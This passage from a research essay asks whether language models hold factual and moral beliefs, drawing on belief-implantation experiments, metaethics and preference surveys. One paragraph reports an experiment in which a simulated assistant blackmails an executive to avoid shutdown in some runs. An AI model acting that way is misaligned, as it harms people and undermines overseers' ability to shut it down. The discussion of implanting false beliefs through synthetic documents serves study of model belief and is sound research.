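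Sturgeon and colleagues' role prompt seems to have affected truth probes very differently from Slocum and colleagues' prompts. One likely reason is that Slocum and colleagues chose prompts to convince the model that a claim was true, while Sturgeon and colleagues told it to be someone who believed the claim. A model can play that role and still use its own knowledge of the aether. These results concern the underlying model, so someone who counts the persona as a separate believer could still say that the Darwin persona accepts the claim.

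### How implanted beliefs differ from ordinary ones

If a model believes a claim rather than just reciting it, we expect it to use the claim when reasoning about distantly related questions, keep it when challenged, and drop it only for good reasons. Many claims implanted by document training pass the first two tests, while claims assigned by role prompts mostly fail the second. This is fairly strong evidence that the tests can distinguish a model that accepts a claim from one that is playing a role.

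The third test is more doubtful. When Slocum and colleagues had a web search return a detailed account of the truth, document-trained models often abandoned the implanted claim. But the original model was about as likely to abandon the truth when the search returned a detailed account of the falsehood. Both models may simply have deferred to an authoritative source rather than responded properly to evidence.

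Implanted claims also differ from ordinary beliefs. When Slocum and colleagues asked trained models whether they had surprising beliefs, the models often mentioned the implanted claim. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" and "unexpected" much more often than ordinary web pages, and the models seem to have learned this along with the claim. One of the probes trained to detect implanted falsehoods also relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical situations. Slocum and colleagues point out that such differences don't show disbelief, since a claim with an unusual history could still guide what the model does.

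Document training can also affect beliefs about unrelated things. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various names belonged to real or fictional things. For invented names such as the mineral "orrenite", the original model gave "real" an average probability of 0.008. Models that had each learned one false fact from documents gave it 0.343, and the model trained to use the tag gave it 0.116. The lower falsity count for other false facts in the lens experiment is consistent with this. Learning one false claim this way may make a model more credulous, which doesn't usually happen to people who learn a wrong fact.

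Implanted beliefs are useful for testing measures of belief, but they are imperfect stand-ins for beliefs learned in pretraining. If a measure can't distinguish a model trained on documents that assert a false claim from a model pretending to believe it, the measure probably can't distinguish belief from pretense elsewhere. A measure that succeeds might be relying on unusual features of implanted claims, so researchers would also need to test it on knowledge they did not implant.

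### Whether any implanted claims were evaluative

Almost all the claims in these experiments were non-evaluative. Slocum and colleagues say they did not test normative beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues told the model that generated their historical statements to leave out subjective and unfalsifiable beliefs, including aesthetic opinions, but they allowed "social/philosophical assumptions since overturned", so some evaluative statements may have been included. Their tests of emergent misalignment included statements that endorse people who committed atrocities, and some of these were presumably evaluative. However, the tested model had been trained on harmful advice rather than on such statements, and its readiness to endorse these people was a side effect.

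Sutradhar and Roger came close in a different way when they put goals in the tag. They used a simulated company in which an AI assistant called Alex could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. With no goal, their trained 27B model did so in 11 of 60 runs. When the system prompt gave the model the primary goal of achieving results instead of worrying about ethics, the number rose to 23. When the tag described this as Alex's primary goal, the number was only 14. The tag makes a factual claim about what Alex wants, and a model could accept that claim without wanting the same thing. The model also may not have accepted the claim at all. Sutradhar and Roger had given this model the extra training with rewards too, which could have taught it to stop mentioning the tag without making it believe the claim.

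Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, report the nearest case of an implanted evaluation. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B on sets of documents about why people use AI assistants. Each set described the same 1,625 situations but gave the users different motives. For example, a prosocial set described researchers using AI to summarise a field so that others could benefit, while an antisocial set described them using it to mislead funders and harm competitors.

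The training changed what the models said about users, and a truth probe scored each model's own version of those claims as more true than the other versions. On a questionnaire about the world in general, prosocial training raised scores for seeing the world as good and safe, and antisocial training lowered them.

The documents made claims about people's motives, in words such as "exploitation" that both describe and condemn. They didn't assert the evaluative claim "the world is good". A model that already regarded exploitation as bad could conclude that the world was worse than it had thought, without changing its standards. To implant an evaluation, researchers would have to keep the described facts the same and change only the verdict. For instance, one set of documents could describe breaking a promise for convenience as wrong, and another could describe the same act, with the same consequences,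 as acceptable.

The models' choices suggest that the training may have changed more than their factual beliefs. Kumar and colleagues gave each model $10 in a game where any money it sent to another player tripled, and the other player could return some of it. When the other player was an AI user with a record of returning money generously, prosocial and antisocial models both predicted they would get about $15 back if they sent everything. But the prosocial models sent about $8.60 and the antisocial models only $3.70. A difference in expected returns can't easily explain this gap. The antisocial models may have put less weight on benefiting AI users, or may have learned to act distrustfully without using their own forecasts.

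## Why claims about value need different evidence

Kumar and colleagues needed forecasts as well as choices to begin separating what their models expected from what the models cared about. It is similarly hard to tell whether a model accepts an evaluative claim, because believing that an act is good and wanting to do it can lead to the same choice. Testing whether a model accepts a claim also requires knowing what the claim means, and philosophers disagree about what gives evaluative words their meaning.

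### Moral Twin Earth

In 1903, the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that nobody can define "good". For any proposed definition, such as "what we desire to desire", a competent speaker can still sensibly ask whether something that fits it is good. Moore concluded that the word refers to a simple property that science can't discover. Sayre-McCord (1997), in *'Good' On Twin Earth*, explains why many philosophers now think this conclusion goes too far. A competent speaker can also sensibly ask whether water is H₂O, even though it is. So "good" might refer to a natural property such as pleasure, although "good" and "pleasure" differ in meaning.

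This reply relies on a causal theory of reference, on which words like "water" refer to whatever causes people, in the right way, to use them. Hilary Putnam illustrated the theory with Twin Earth, an imaginary planet where the clear liquid in the lakes isn't H₂O. The inhabitants call it "water", but their word refers to that liquid and ours to H₂O. If a visitor from Earth says "That isn't water" and a local says "Yes, it is", both can be right.

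Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons changed the example to test whether "good" works the same way. On Moral Twin Earth, people use "good" as we do, to recommend actions, give praise and decide what to do. But suppose our use of the word follows whatever maximises happiness, while theirs follows whatever a person could will as a universal law. We might then call it good to kill one innocent person to save many, and they would deny that it is good. On the causal theory, each side would be talking about a different property, so both could be right. Horgan and Timmons think the two sides clearly disagree. They conclude that "good" has the same meaning on both planets because it has the same role in guiding action.

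### What a model learns from the pattern of use

Horgan and Timmons's example is about people, so applying it to language models takes a further step. Suppose that engineers train one model on Earth's texts and another on Moral Twin Earth's. Each model learns which acts its community calls good or wrong. In a sense it also learns the role of these words, because the texts record, for example, that people who call an act wrong tend to avoid it and to reproach anyone who does it. But predicting reproach is different from being disposed to reproach anyone, just as an anthropologist may know which foods a community calls unclean and still be willing to eat them.

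Whether language models mean "good" by "good" depends on whose actions the word has to guide. If it only has to guide the community that wrote the texts, the models can inherit its meaning, as Lederman and Mahowald think they inherit the meanings of other words. Their sentences would then be evaluative even if they had no effect on what the models did. If the word has to guide the speaker, a model that has learned only how people use it is like an anthropologist who can use a community's moral words without being guided by them, and its sentence "Lying is wrong" is closer to a report of what people call wrong. Researchers would then need evidence about the model's choices just to establish what the sentence means, which they don't need for "Paris is the capital of France."

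Naturalists, who think that moral properties are natural properties, have several replies to Moral Twin Earth. Sayre-McCord agrees that "good" doesn't refer to whichever natural property prompts its use. He thinks it refers to a moral kind, and that we use moral theory to find out what belongs to a moral kind, much as we use chemistry to find out which liquids are water. On his view, utilitarians and followers of John Rawls apply "just" to different institutions but still count as disagreeing about justice, as long as both are responding to institutions that really are just.

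He also imagines a community that applies "just" only to whatever follows its existing social rules, however unfair those rules are. He thinks these people are talking about social approval, even if the word guides their actions. This suggests a test for models. Suppose a model calls an eviction just and cites the local rules. A researcher could tell it in one conversation that the landlords wrote the rules to benefit themselves, and in another that most residents have turned against the rules. If the model changed its verdict only in the second conversation, that would suggest that it uses "just" to mean "socially approved". But the test relies on the researcher's own moral view, because she has to assume that self-serving rules matter to justice and popularity doesn't.

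Väyrynen, in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, defends Richard Boyd's version of the causal theory, on which a word refers to a property only if using the word lets people learn more about that property over time. If both communities' views would converge as they kept reasoning without bias, Boyd's theory implies that they were probably talking about the same thing all along. If their views would never converge, Väyrynen thinks it is no longer clear that they mean the same thing. Golub, in *Normative reference as a normative question*, replies that we also seem to disagree with people whose morality is radically different, such as a community that cares above all about personal honour and purity. On Boyd's theory, their word "wrong" would probably refer to something else or to nothing.

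Boyd also claimed that non-human linguists without any moral commitments could work out what "good" refers to by finding the property that best explains what people achieve through moral talk. Golub doubts this because the linguists couldn't tell which results were moral achievements without judging which goals are worth pursuing. A model that has learned only how people use moral words resembles these linguists. If Boyd is right, the model could identify goodness and have true beliefs about it without caring about it. If Golub is right, the model would need to make value judgements itself or accept each community's own account of its moral achievements.

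In *Moral Kombat*, Elliott and Isserow reject the assumption that people must mean the same thing by their words to disagree. They think disagreement depends on the speakers' attitudes. If so, the two imaginary models' opposite verdicts don't show that their words share a meaning, and the models disagree only if they have conflicting attitudes. Without such attitudes, they could contradict each other without disagreeing, as two textbooks can.

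### What accepting a moral claim involves

Suppose a model outputs "Lying is wrong" and the sentence has its ordinary meaning. The evidence needed to show that the model accepts the claim depends on what kind of state a moral judgement is.

Motivational internalism holds that nobody can judge an act wrong without being at least somewhat motivated not to do it. In *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions*, Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues describe a friend who agrees that people in her position ought to give to charity but has no motivation to give even a tiny amount. An internalist would say that she doesn't really accept the claim. Conditional versions of internalism apply only to people who are, for example, rational or psychologically normal. Externalism holds that the connection between judgement and motivation isn't necessary, so the friend may be fully convinced and not care.

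*Noncognitivism Without Expressivism* (Beddor 2022) defines expressivism as the view that moral sentences express desire-like attitudes instead of describing the world. Expressivists usually also accept noncognitivism, the view that moral beliefs are themselves desire-like. For a noncognitivist, to believe that stealing is wrong is to disapprove of stealing, or to prefer that nobody steals.

These views can be extended to models as follows:

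| View | Evidence that a model accepts "Lying is wrong" | What a complete lack of motivation not to lie would show |
|---|---|---|
| Externalism | Ordinary evidence of belief, such as stable answers and sensible inferences from the claim | Very little, since the model may accept the claim and not care |
| Internalism | Ordinary evidence of belief and choices that reveal some motivation not to lie | The model doesn't accept the claim |
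| Expressivism, with noncognitivism | Choices and other signs of disapproval, with answers as indirect evidence of the same attitude | The model doesn't accept the claim |

Internalists require only some motivation to act on a value claim, and other motives may outweigh it. A model that lies when a user offers it a strong reason could still accept that lying is wrong. A better test would make honesty and lying equally easy and equally useful for the task, so that even a slight motivation to be honest would decide what the model does. If the model lied in half of these cases, an internalist would have good reason to doubt that it accepts the claim. Internalists who apply the requirement only to rational or normal agents would also have to decide what counts as a rational or normal model.

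### The amoralist

An amoralist sincerely judges that an act is wrong but has no motivation to avoid it. Internalists say no such person could exist. Shaun Nichols tested whether ordinary people agree by telling 26 students about John, a psychopathic criminal who has killed people for their money. John says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care. When Nichols asked whether John really understands that hurting others is wrong, 85% of the students said yes.

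Björnsson and colleagues put the same question to 93 people online, and only 48% said yes. They also point out that John could, consistent with the story, have a faint motivation that he always overrides, and that people might think he has understanding but not belief. They then ran studies in which the character clearly had no motivation, and concluded that most people probably have an internalist conception of moral belief. This is evidence about how people use the concept, and Björnsson and colleagues acknowledge that the theory may depend on how moral thinking actually works.

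A model could resemble John. It might explain why lies damage trust, condemn a liar in a novel and correct a student's moral reasoning, yet write fraudulent advertisements whenever someone asks, without hesitating or suggesting an honest version. Even if they agreed about everything the model does, an externalist could say it accepts that lying is wrong, while an internalist would say it only knows what people call wrong.

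*In the Thick of Moral Motivation* distinguishes thin belief, which is only representing something as true and storing it as information, from thick belief, which also involves something like emotional endorsement or acting on the claim. Perhaps internalism is true of thick moral beliefs and externalism of thin ones. Some of the evidence comes from responses to a story about Karen, whose parents taught her that the Earth is at the centre of the universe. She still accepts this, but answers "true" to a physics exam question about whether the Earth revolves around the Sun. Nearly half the participants said that she knows it does but doesn't believe it. When asked instead whether she thinks it does, at least on some level, more people said yes than said that she knows it.

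Karen's case concerns astronomy, so the gap between storing a claim and endorsing it isn't limited to morality. Researchers could avoid some of the dispute by reporting separately whether a model treats "Lying is wrong" as information and whether the claim guides its choices. A noncognitivist would still deny that the first result alone shows any kind of moral belief.

### When the content is descriptive and the attitude is not

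Beddor accepts noncognitivism but rejects expressivism. He gives moral sentences ordinary truth conditions, and says that a moral belief is a desire-like state.

On his account, "People ought to give to charity" is true if people give to charity in all the best of the relevant possible situations, as ranked by a standard that the context supplies. For "Hospital visitors ought to leave by 8pm", the ranking comes from the hospital's regulations. But in "Ana believes that people ought to give to charity", it comes from Ana's own desires. Whether she believes the sentence therefore depends partly on what she wants, even though the sentence describes the world.

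Beddor gives the example of Ana, who wants only to promote wellbeing but whose psychoanalyst convinces her that she cares only about acquiring possessions. She then sees a child drowning. She could easily save the child, but doing so would ruin her clothes. If moral beliefs were beliefs about one's own desires, Ana would believe that she ought to let the child drown. On Beddor's view, her moral beliefs depend on what she actually desires, so she believes that she ought to save the child.

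If Beddor is right, a model's description of its own values could be as mistaken as Ana's. A truth probe might not help either, because it might show that the model treats "You ought not to lie" as true according to its developer's rules. A hospital visitor can similarly know that she ought to leave by 8pm and not care whether anyone does. The model would then represent the content correctly without having the attitude that makes up a moral belief.

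### Accuracy and coherence for evaluative claims

Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of accuracy requires sentences with agreed labels, and many evaluative claims don't have them. Researchers can still use cases on which nearly everyone agrees, such as the wrongness of gratuitous torture. A marker that fails on these cases probably isn't a marker of moral belief, but passing isn't enough to show that it is one, because it may only be tracking what people condemn.

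History helps a little because many past societies accepted slavery, so researchers can distinguish a marker that follows the opinion of the time from one that marks slavery as wrong in every period. But they can't use history to separate "wrong" from "condemned by most people today". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes the related facsimile problem of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral question or reproducing patterns from its training data.

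Labels that people agree on would also miss part of what some developers want. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) uses "good values" to mean genuine care and ethical motivation combined with practical wisdom, not a fixed set of correct values. A model could match every agreed label without having that motivation.

Coherence transfers better, because checking it doesn't require labels, but researchers need to be careful with negation. Beddor compares three people:

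- Benny believes that we ought not to give to charity.
- Cara believes that it is not the case that we ought to give, because she is indifferent to whether anyone does.
- Dev doesn't believe that we ought to give, because he has no settled opinion.

Benny, Cara and Dev would all decline to affirm "We ought to give to charity". A researcher who took this as evidence for "We ought not to give" would be right only about Benny. Noncognitivists have had trouble explaining the differences, because "not wanting people to give" seems to describe both Cara and Dev. Beddor's solution is to look at a person's desires together with the factual possibilities she leaves open. In his example, Dev thinks giving is obligatory if it relieves suffering and optional if it doesn't, and he isn't sure whether it does. A researcher could apply this to a model by asking what people ought to do if giving relieves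 suffering. The answer from a model like Dev would be that they ought to give, while the answer from one like Cara would still express indifference.

Models often fail simpler tests of coherence. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) told models to adopt a single ethical stance, gave them scenarios that differed only slightly, and found that their verdicts were inconsistent. This mainly tests whether a model can apply an assigned stance, so it is weaker evidence about any stance of its own. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) induced emotions in seven models before asking how acceptable various acts were. The models rated the acts more acceptable under positive emotions and less acceptable under negative ones, which reversed up to 20% of their yes-or-no verdicts. More capable models were less susceptible.

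If the emotion had nothing to do with the act, a reversal counts against stable acceptance on all three views. But moods affect people's moral judgements too, and we don't usually conclude that they have no moral beliefs.

*Meta-ethics and AI* (Lu, 2026) sets a higher standard. It says that an AI system has its own ethics only if it works out the principles it should follow, intends to act on them, and revises them when it finds inconsistencies. Lu says that current models don't qualify because they produce apparent moral judgements by predicting tokens and can't derive their own principles. The argument from token prediction is the redescription fallacy again, and whether models can derive principles is an empirical question. Lu's standard is also for having one's own ethics, which takes more than accepting moral principles. People learn most of their moral principles from others, and many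 accept them without deriving them.

### Uniformity and use for evaluative claims

Uniformity requires that a single method for reading beliefs work across subjects. For moral claims, even the outputs vary with features of the prompt that shouldn't matter. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reviews studies in which models' scores for advanced moral reasoning fell substantially when researchers changed the language or the prompt. In other work, models changed their moral justifications to match the political identity suggested in the prompt.

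*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that simple probes of a model's internals can detect moral foundations, which are broad areas of moral concern such as care, fairness and loyalty. But detecting that a story is about fairness is different from judging that someone in it acted unfairly, so this evidence doesn't yet identify a marker of moral belief.

It is also unclear whether the same marker of belief should work for both facts and values. If moral beliefs are ordinary beliefs, a probe trained on facts about cities should ideally work on "Lying is wrong" as well. If they are more like desires, as noncognitivists hold, there is no reason to expect this, and the probe's failure wouldn't show that the model lacks moral beliefs. Researchers who require one marker for both are therefore assuming that noncognitivism is false.

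The standard of use becomes ambiguous when applied to claims about value. When Herrmann and Levinstein imagine weakening a model's belief that umbrellas keep people dry, the goal of staying dry is fixed, so a change in the model's advice points to a change in belief. Suppose instead that researchers shift a marker for "Lying is wrong" towards falsity and the model starts to lie more. They may have weakened a belief that lying is wrong, an aversion to lying, or an expectation that people will object to lies. An externalist needs to separate the first two, while a noncognitivist might regard them as the same thing if the aversion is of the right kind.

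### How one choice can have two explanations

Ordinary decision theory shows why a choice alone can't separate belief from preference. Suppose a model reads a user's email and must decide whether to warn her that a message is a scam. Let p be the model's credence that the message is a scam, B the loss from missing a real scam, and C the loss from a false alarm.

If the model warns her, the expected cost is (1 − p)C, because a warning is a mistake only if the message is genuine. If it stays silent, the expected cost is pB. It should therefore warn her when:

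pB > (1 − p)C

or equivalently when:

p > C/(B + C)

Suppose one model has a credence of 0.4 and treats a missed scam as twice as bad as a false alarm, so B/C = 2. Its threshold is 1/3, so it warns the user. A second model has a credence of 0.6 and treats the two mistakes as equally bad, so B/C = 1. Its threshold is 1/2, so it also warns her. An observer who sees only the warning can't tell whether the model was fairly confident or especially worried about scams.

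Smolin and Wilder avoided this problem by stating in the instructions how bad each kind of error is, so that they could infer p from the model's decisions. But "missing a scam is twice as bad as a false alarm" is itself a claim about value, and researchers can't test whether a model accepts it by first telling the model that it is true. They could fix the probability instead. If the model believes that 40% of such messages are scams and still warns the user, B/C must be greater than 1.5.

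That method isn't available when the uncertain claim is itself moral. Suppose a model leaves meat off a canteen menu. It may have a credence of 0.4 that eating meat is wrong and care a lot about avoiding wrongdoing, or a credence of 0.6 and care less. Researchers have no statistics that would fix the model's credence.

### Recovering beliefs and preferences from many choices

A single choice is very little evidence of what an agent values. But Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage proved that consistent preferences over enough options reveal both an agent's credences (her degrees of belief) and her utilities (numbers for how much she values each outcome). Herrmann and Levinstein mention this tradition but doubt that language models have the kind of preferences it requires.

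Two extra choices would be enough to distinguish the models in the scam example:

1. To find B/C, offer the model a choice between a certain false alarm and a lottery with a known probability q of a missed scam. If it is indifferent, then C = qB, so B/C = 1/q. The first model is indifferent when q is 0.5, and the second when q is 1.
2. To find p, offer it a benefit if the message is a scam, or the same benefit if someone draws a red ball from an urn of 100. The first model is indifferent when 40 of the balls are red, and the second when 60 are.

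The method assumes that the benefit is worth the same to the model whether or not the message is a scam. It also assumes that the model is expressing preferences, when it might just be treating the offers as an exercise in probability.

A ratio inferred from a model's outputs shows, at most, how much worse the model treats one outcome than another. If the model treats failing to protect people as twice as bad as bothering them, that could come from a judgement that the failure is morally worse, a concern about lawsuits, or a habit from training. Beddor makes a similar point about people, who can want knowledge for its own sake without thinking that anyone is morally required to seek it.

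He mentions two proposals for what makes an attitude moral. One ties moral attitudes to blame, guilt and resentment. The other requires impartiality, so that a moral preference is one we would still have if we didn't know which position in society we would occupy. Researchers could test for the first by checking whether the model criticises other email filters that let scams through. They could test for the second by checking whether it keeps the same ratio when it doesn't know if it will be advising people who receive scams or honest businesses whose messages get flagged. A model could pass these tests by imitating moral talk, but if its ratio changed with its client's interests, that would suggest it was taking the client's side rather than judging impartially.

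### Whether disagreement explains the difficulty

Evaluative claims may be hard to test only because people disagree about them. Sayre-McCord notes that there is less consensus about the nature of value than about the nature of water, which makes Moral Twin Earth cases harder to construct. If disagreement were the only reason, contested factual claims should cause the same problems and settled evaluative claims should not.

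The table compares other claims with forecasts, such as the one about a climate recession, and with claims that historians dispute, such as the claim that Richard III had his nephews killed. The comparison is based on argument, not experiment.

| Claim | Are there agreed labels? | Can instructions set the costs of a mistake independently of the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France. | Yes | Yes |
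| Climate change will cause a global recession by 2050. | Not yet | Yes |
| Richard III had his nephews killed. | No | Yes |
| Gratuitous torture is wrong. | Yes, by consensus | No |
| Eating meat is wrong. | No | No |

Disagreement seems to explain the first column fairly well. Researchers can't test a model's accuracy about either Richard III or eating meat. A bet on either claim would need a judge, so the model might bet on the judge's opinion. Forecasts are easier, since researchers can wait for the result or test the model on similar forecasts whose results are already known. For Richard III, historians at least broadly agree on what evidence would matter, such as a written order from the king.

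The second column doesn't track whether people disagree. Suppose a model is writing a museum label and must decide whether to blame Richard. Without telling it anything about what Richard did, researchers could instruct it to treat blaming an innocent man as twice as bad as clearing a guilty one. The model should then blame him only if its credence in his guilt is above 2/3. Researchers could vary how bad each error is and estimate the model's credence from its decisions, even though nobody knows whether Richard was guilty.

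The claim "Gratuitous torture is wrong" is itself partly about how much torture should matter to a decision. Researchers could still instruct a model to treat helping a torturer as only slightly worse than refusing a harmless request. An externalist could use the model's decisions under those instructions to estimate its credence in the claim. An internalist would object that the instructions replace the motivation she is looking for, so the decisions might show only that the model is obedient.

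Choices that depend on factual beliefs can be ambiguous too. A programming agent might keep some files because it believes the backup failed or because it wants a second copy. Researchers can test these explanations by changing how much the files are worth without changing whether the backup failed. But if a model refuses to help a torturer, they can't remove its concern about torture and leave its moral judgement unchanged unless, as externalism holds, a model can judge torture wrong without being motivated to oppose it.

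## Experiments comparing stated values with choices

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from what people choose. Comparing the two could show whether a model that calls honesty important also acts as if it were. In most of these experiments, though, the model's choice is a written answer about an imaginary situation, so researchers are comparing two kinds of answer. Only a few experiments test whether a model's apparent values affect the work it does for a user.

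### Surveys of moral scenarios

In an early large survey, *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave 28 models short scenarios with two possible actions each. In 687 scenarios, one action was clearly better, such as slowing down for a pedestrian instead of accelerating. In another 680, neither action was clearly better, such as when a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks for help to end her life.

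Because models' answers depend on wording, the researchers asked about each scenario in six ways, using three question templates and listing the two actions in both orders. They sampled five or ten answers to each version and calculated the share that favoured each action. They averaged these shares across the six versions to get their main estimate of what the model "believed".

An average of 0.5 can mean different things. Suppose that one model always picks whichever action comes first, while another picks at random. The table shows how they would respond to the mother's request:

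| Model | Share refusing to help when refusal comes first | Share refusing when it comes second | Average | Uncertainty | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first action | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Uncertainty is the entropy of the answers to one version of the question, −Σ p log₂ p, averaged over the versions. Consistency is 1 minus the average divergence between the distribution of answers to each version and the average distribution over all versions. The model that always picks the action listed first is certain every time but has no view about the mother, whereas the model that answers at random might be undecided.

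Most models favoured the commonsense action in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. Some of the smallest models were uncertain even in the clear scenarios, and OpenAI's small models were among them because their answers changed with the form of the question. Several large commercial models had clear preferences in the ambiguous scenarios, typically favouring one action by about 80% to 20%. Four of them, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, agreed closely with one another, and all four strongly favoured refusing the mother's request. Scherrer and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences produced this agreement.

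The survey uses consistency to judge whether a model accepts the answers it gives. Inconsistency counts against acceptance, because a model that reverses its verdict when the options swap places has not settled on either. Consistency is weaker evidence for acceptance, since a model could consistently reproduce what people usually say. Some models declined to answer, so the researchers instructed them not to reply that language models can't answer moral questions. If a model still gave no valid answer to one version of a question, they recorded 0.5, which doesn't distinguish refusing to judge from being evenly divided.

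More recent models are less often undecided. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models on 302 of the ambiguous scenarios, and 19 leaned towards the action that followed the moral rule. They then rewrote the scenarios to spell out the benefits of breaking the rule, describe the victims' suffering vividly, or replace strangers with family or friends. Nearly all the models became more likely to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. The size of the shift depended little on how firmly a model had followed the rules in the original scenarios.

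They also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the scenarios. People shifted most when the victims were close to them (12 points) and least when the text spelled out the benefits (8 points), while most models responded most strongly to the benefits. A model that agreed with people about the original scenarios didn't necessarily shift as they did.

These shifts don't show that the models lack moral beliefs. Whether someone should change her verdict when the hostages are her own children depends on whether she thinks we owe more to our families or that everyone counts equally. Researchers can't classify a shift as instability without taking a moral position themselves or finding out which considerations the model treats as relevant. Shifts caused by vivid description are the clearest case of instability, since few people think suffering matters more because it is described in detail. Even then,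 the detail might be evidence that the suffering is worse than the plainer description suggested.

### Fitting choices to a utility function

Researchers can also test whether many of a model's choices fit a single ranking. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, drew pairs from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 models which state of the world they would prefer in each pair and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer.

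They assumed that each outcome x has a utility that varies randomly around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability that the model chooses x over y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, converts the gap between the averages into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. Researchers use software to find the averages and variances that best fit the observed choices, then check how well those values predict other choices.

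The fit was good for the largest models. Preferences form a cycle when a model chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. Mazeika and colleagues found cycles in under 1% of triples for the largest models. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The fitted utilities also implied some disturbing trade-offs. For example, GPT-4o's utilities implied that one life in Japan was worth roughly ten in the United States.

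They conclude that models have value systems in a meaningful sense. The results show that one ranking summarises a large model's answers and predicts new ones, which is what an interpretationist would look for. But a ranking can be coherent without being a ranking of value. A program that always chose the outcome whose description came first in the alphabet would never produce a cycle. Translating the descriptions would change that program's ranking, and *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) notes that the models' coherence survived translation into seven languages. A model that chose whatever people expect an AI assistant to choose would be harder to detect, because its ranking would survive translation too.

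Ranking options coherently is also easier than assigning them coherent amounts. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate what a person would pay for various items. Someone who would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another should be willing to pay $10 to swap the second for the first. They found that no single utility function could accurately summarise the models' estimates. The estimates concerned other people's preferences, so the result doesn't refute the claim that models have values of their own, but it is a reason to be cautious about precise exchange rates between lives. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) describes a related test that uses seven versions of an outcome, ordered from weaker to stronger, and checks whether a model's preferences follow the same order.

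Seriously incoherent answers would be evidence against attributing one stable set of values to a model. Coherent answers could mean that the model accepts that the higher-ranked outcome is better, that it wants that outcome to happen, or only that it answers questions about preferences consistently. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) classifies these answers as stated preferences because the prompt asks the model what it prefers. It found that coherence also increased with capability when models chose between real-world tasks.

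### Forced choices and neutral answers

A prompt that accepts only "A" or "B" makes a model appear to have a preference even if it has none. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, studied how much this affects the measured gap between stated and revealed preferences in 24 models.

The study used 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity, that an earlier study had taken from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. To measure stated preferences, the researchers asked models to compare two values in the abstract. To measure revealed preferences, they gave models 3,000 dilemmas in which each action favoured different values. They then ranked the values with Elo ratings, a chess scoring system that gives more credit for beating stronger opponents. Models had to pick a side in the forced version, but could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends"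 in the expanded version.

They compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation. For n values without ties, where d is the difference between a value's two ranks, it is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Forced choice can create a gap between a model's stated values and its choices. Take a hypothetical model whose only settled priority is that creativity matters less than justice, privacy and truthfulness, with no preference among those three. When forced to choose between two of the three in the abstract, it picks the one that comes first alphabetically. When forced to choose in a dilemma, it picks the more cautious action, which happens to favour truthfulness over privacy and privacy over justice.

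| Value | Stated rank, forced | Stated rank, neutral answers allowed | Revealed rank, forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 1 | 2 (tied) | 3 |
| Privacy | 2 | 2 (tied) | 2 |
| Truthfulness | 3 | 2 (tied) | 1 |
| Creativity | 4 | 4 | 4 |

When both rankings come from forced choices, the squared rank differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/60 = 0.2. A researcher might conclude that the model hardly acts on its stated values, even though its one real priority is the same in both rankings. If the model can give neutral answers when stating its preferences, the other three values tie and the correlation rises to 0.77. Neither forced ranking contains cycles, so a coherence test would not reveal that most of the order was arbitrary.

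Mahajan and colleagues found a similar change in real models. When they allowed neutral answers to the abstract comparisons but still forced a choice in the dilemmas, the correlation rose markedly across models, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. More capable models also tended to have higher correlations under this procedure, but not when every choice was forced.

When the researchers allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. They excluded neutral answers from the rankings, and some models answered neutrally so often that few decisive choices remained. The low correlation therefore mostly reflects a lack of choices to rank, and doesn't show that the models acted against their stated values.

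The higher correlation also needs some caution, because models gave neutral answers to between 48% and 100% of the abstract comparisons, and the correlation could be high even for a model that had stated very few preferences. "Depends" is often the sensible answer to whether privacy matters more than truthfulness, because the question leaves out the details. It is more surprising in a dilemma that includes those details, where it might reflect real uncertainty or a trained habit of avoiding controversy. Researchers could ask the model what its answer depends on, add that detail, and check whether its choice matches its explanation.

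Mahajan and colleagues also tried putting each model's stated ranking into its system prompt before giving it the dilemmas. This didn't reliably help, and for the Claude models it consistently lowered the correlation. Even a model that accepted its own ranking might have trouble following it, because applying 16 ranked values to a dilemma is difficult. Earlier work found that this kind of prompt helped more when there were only three values.

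These experiments assume that the values a model accepts should predict its choices. Changing the permitted answers closed much of the gap, so a low correlation under forced choice is first a reason to doubt the measure, rather than the model's acceptance of the values. There would be stronger evidence against acceptance if a model said, without being forced, that one value should take priority in a described situation, and then chose the other in that same situation. Even then, researchers would have to rule out occasional error. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this by estimating a model's preferences together with a rate of random lapses. With a lapse rate of 20%, even a model with an overwhelming preference would choose its favoured option only 90% of the time.

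### Reported priorities and inferred priorities

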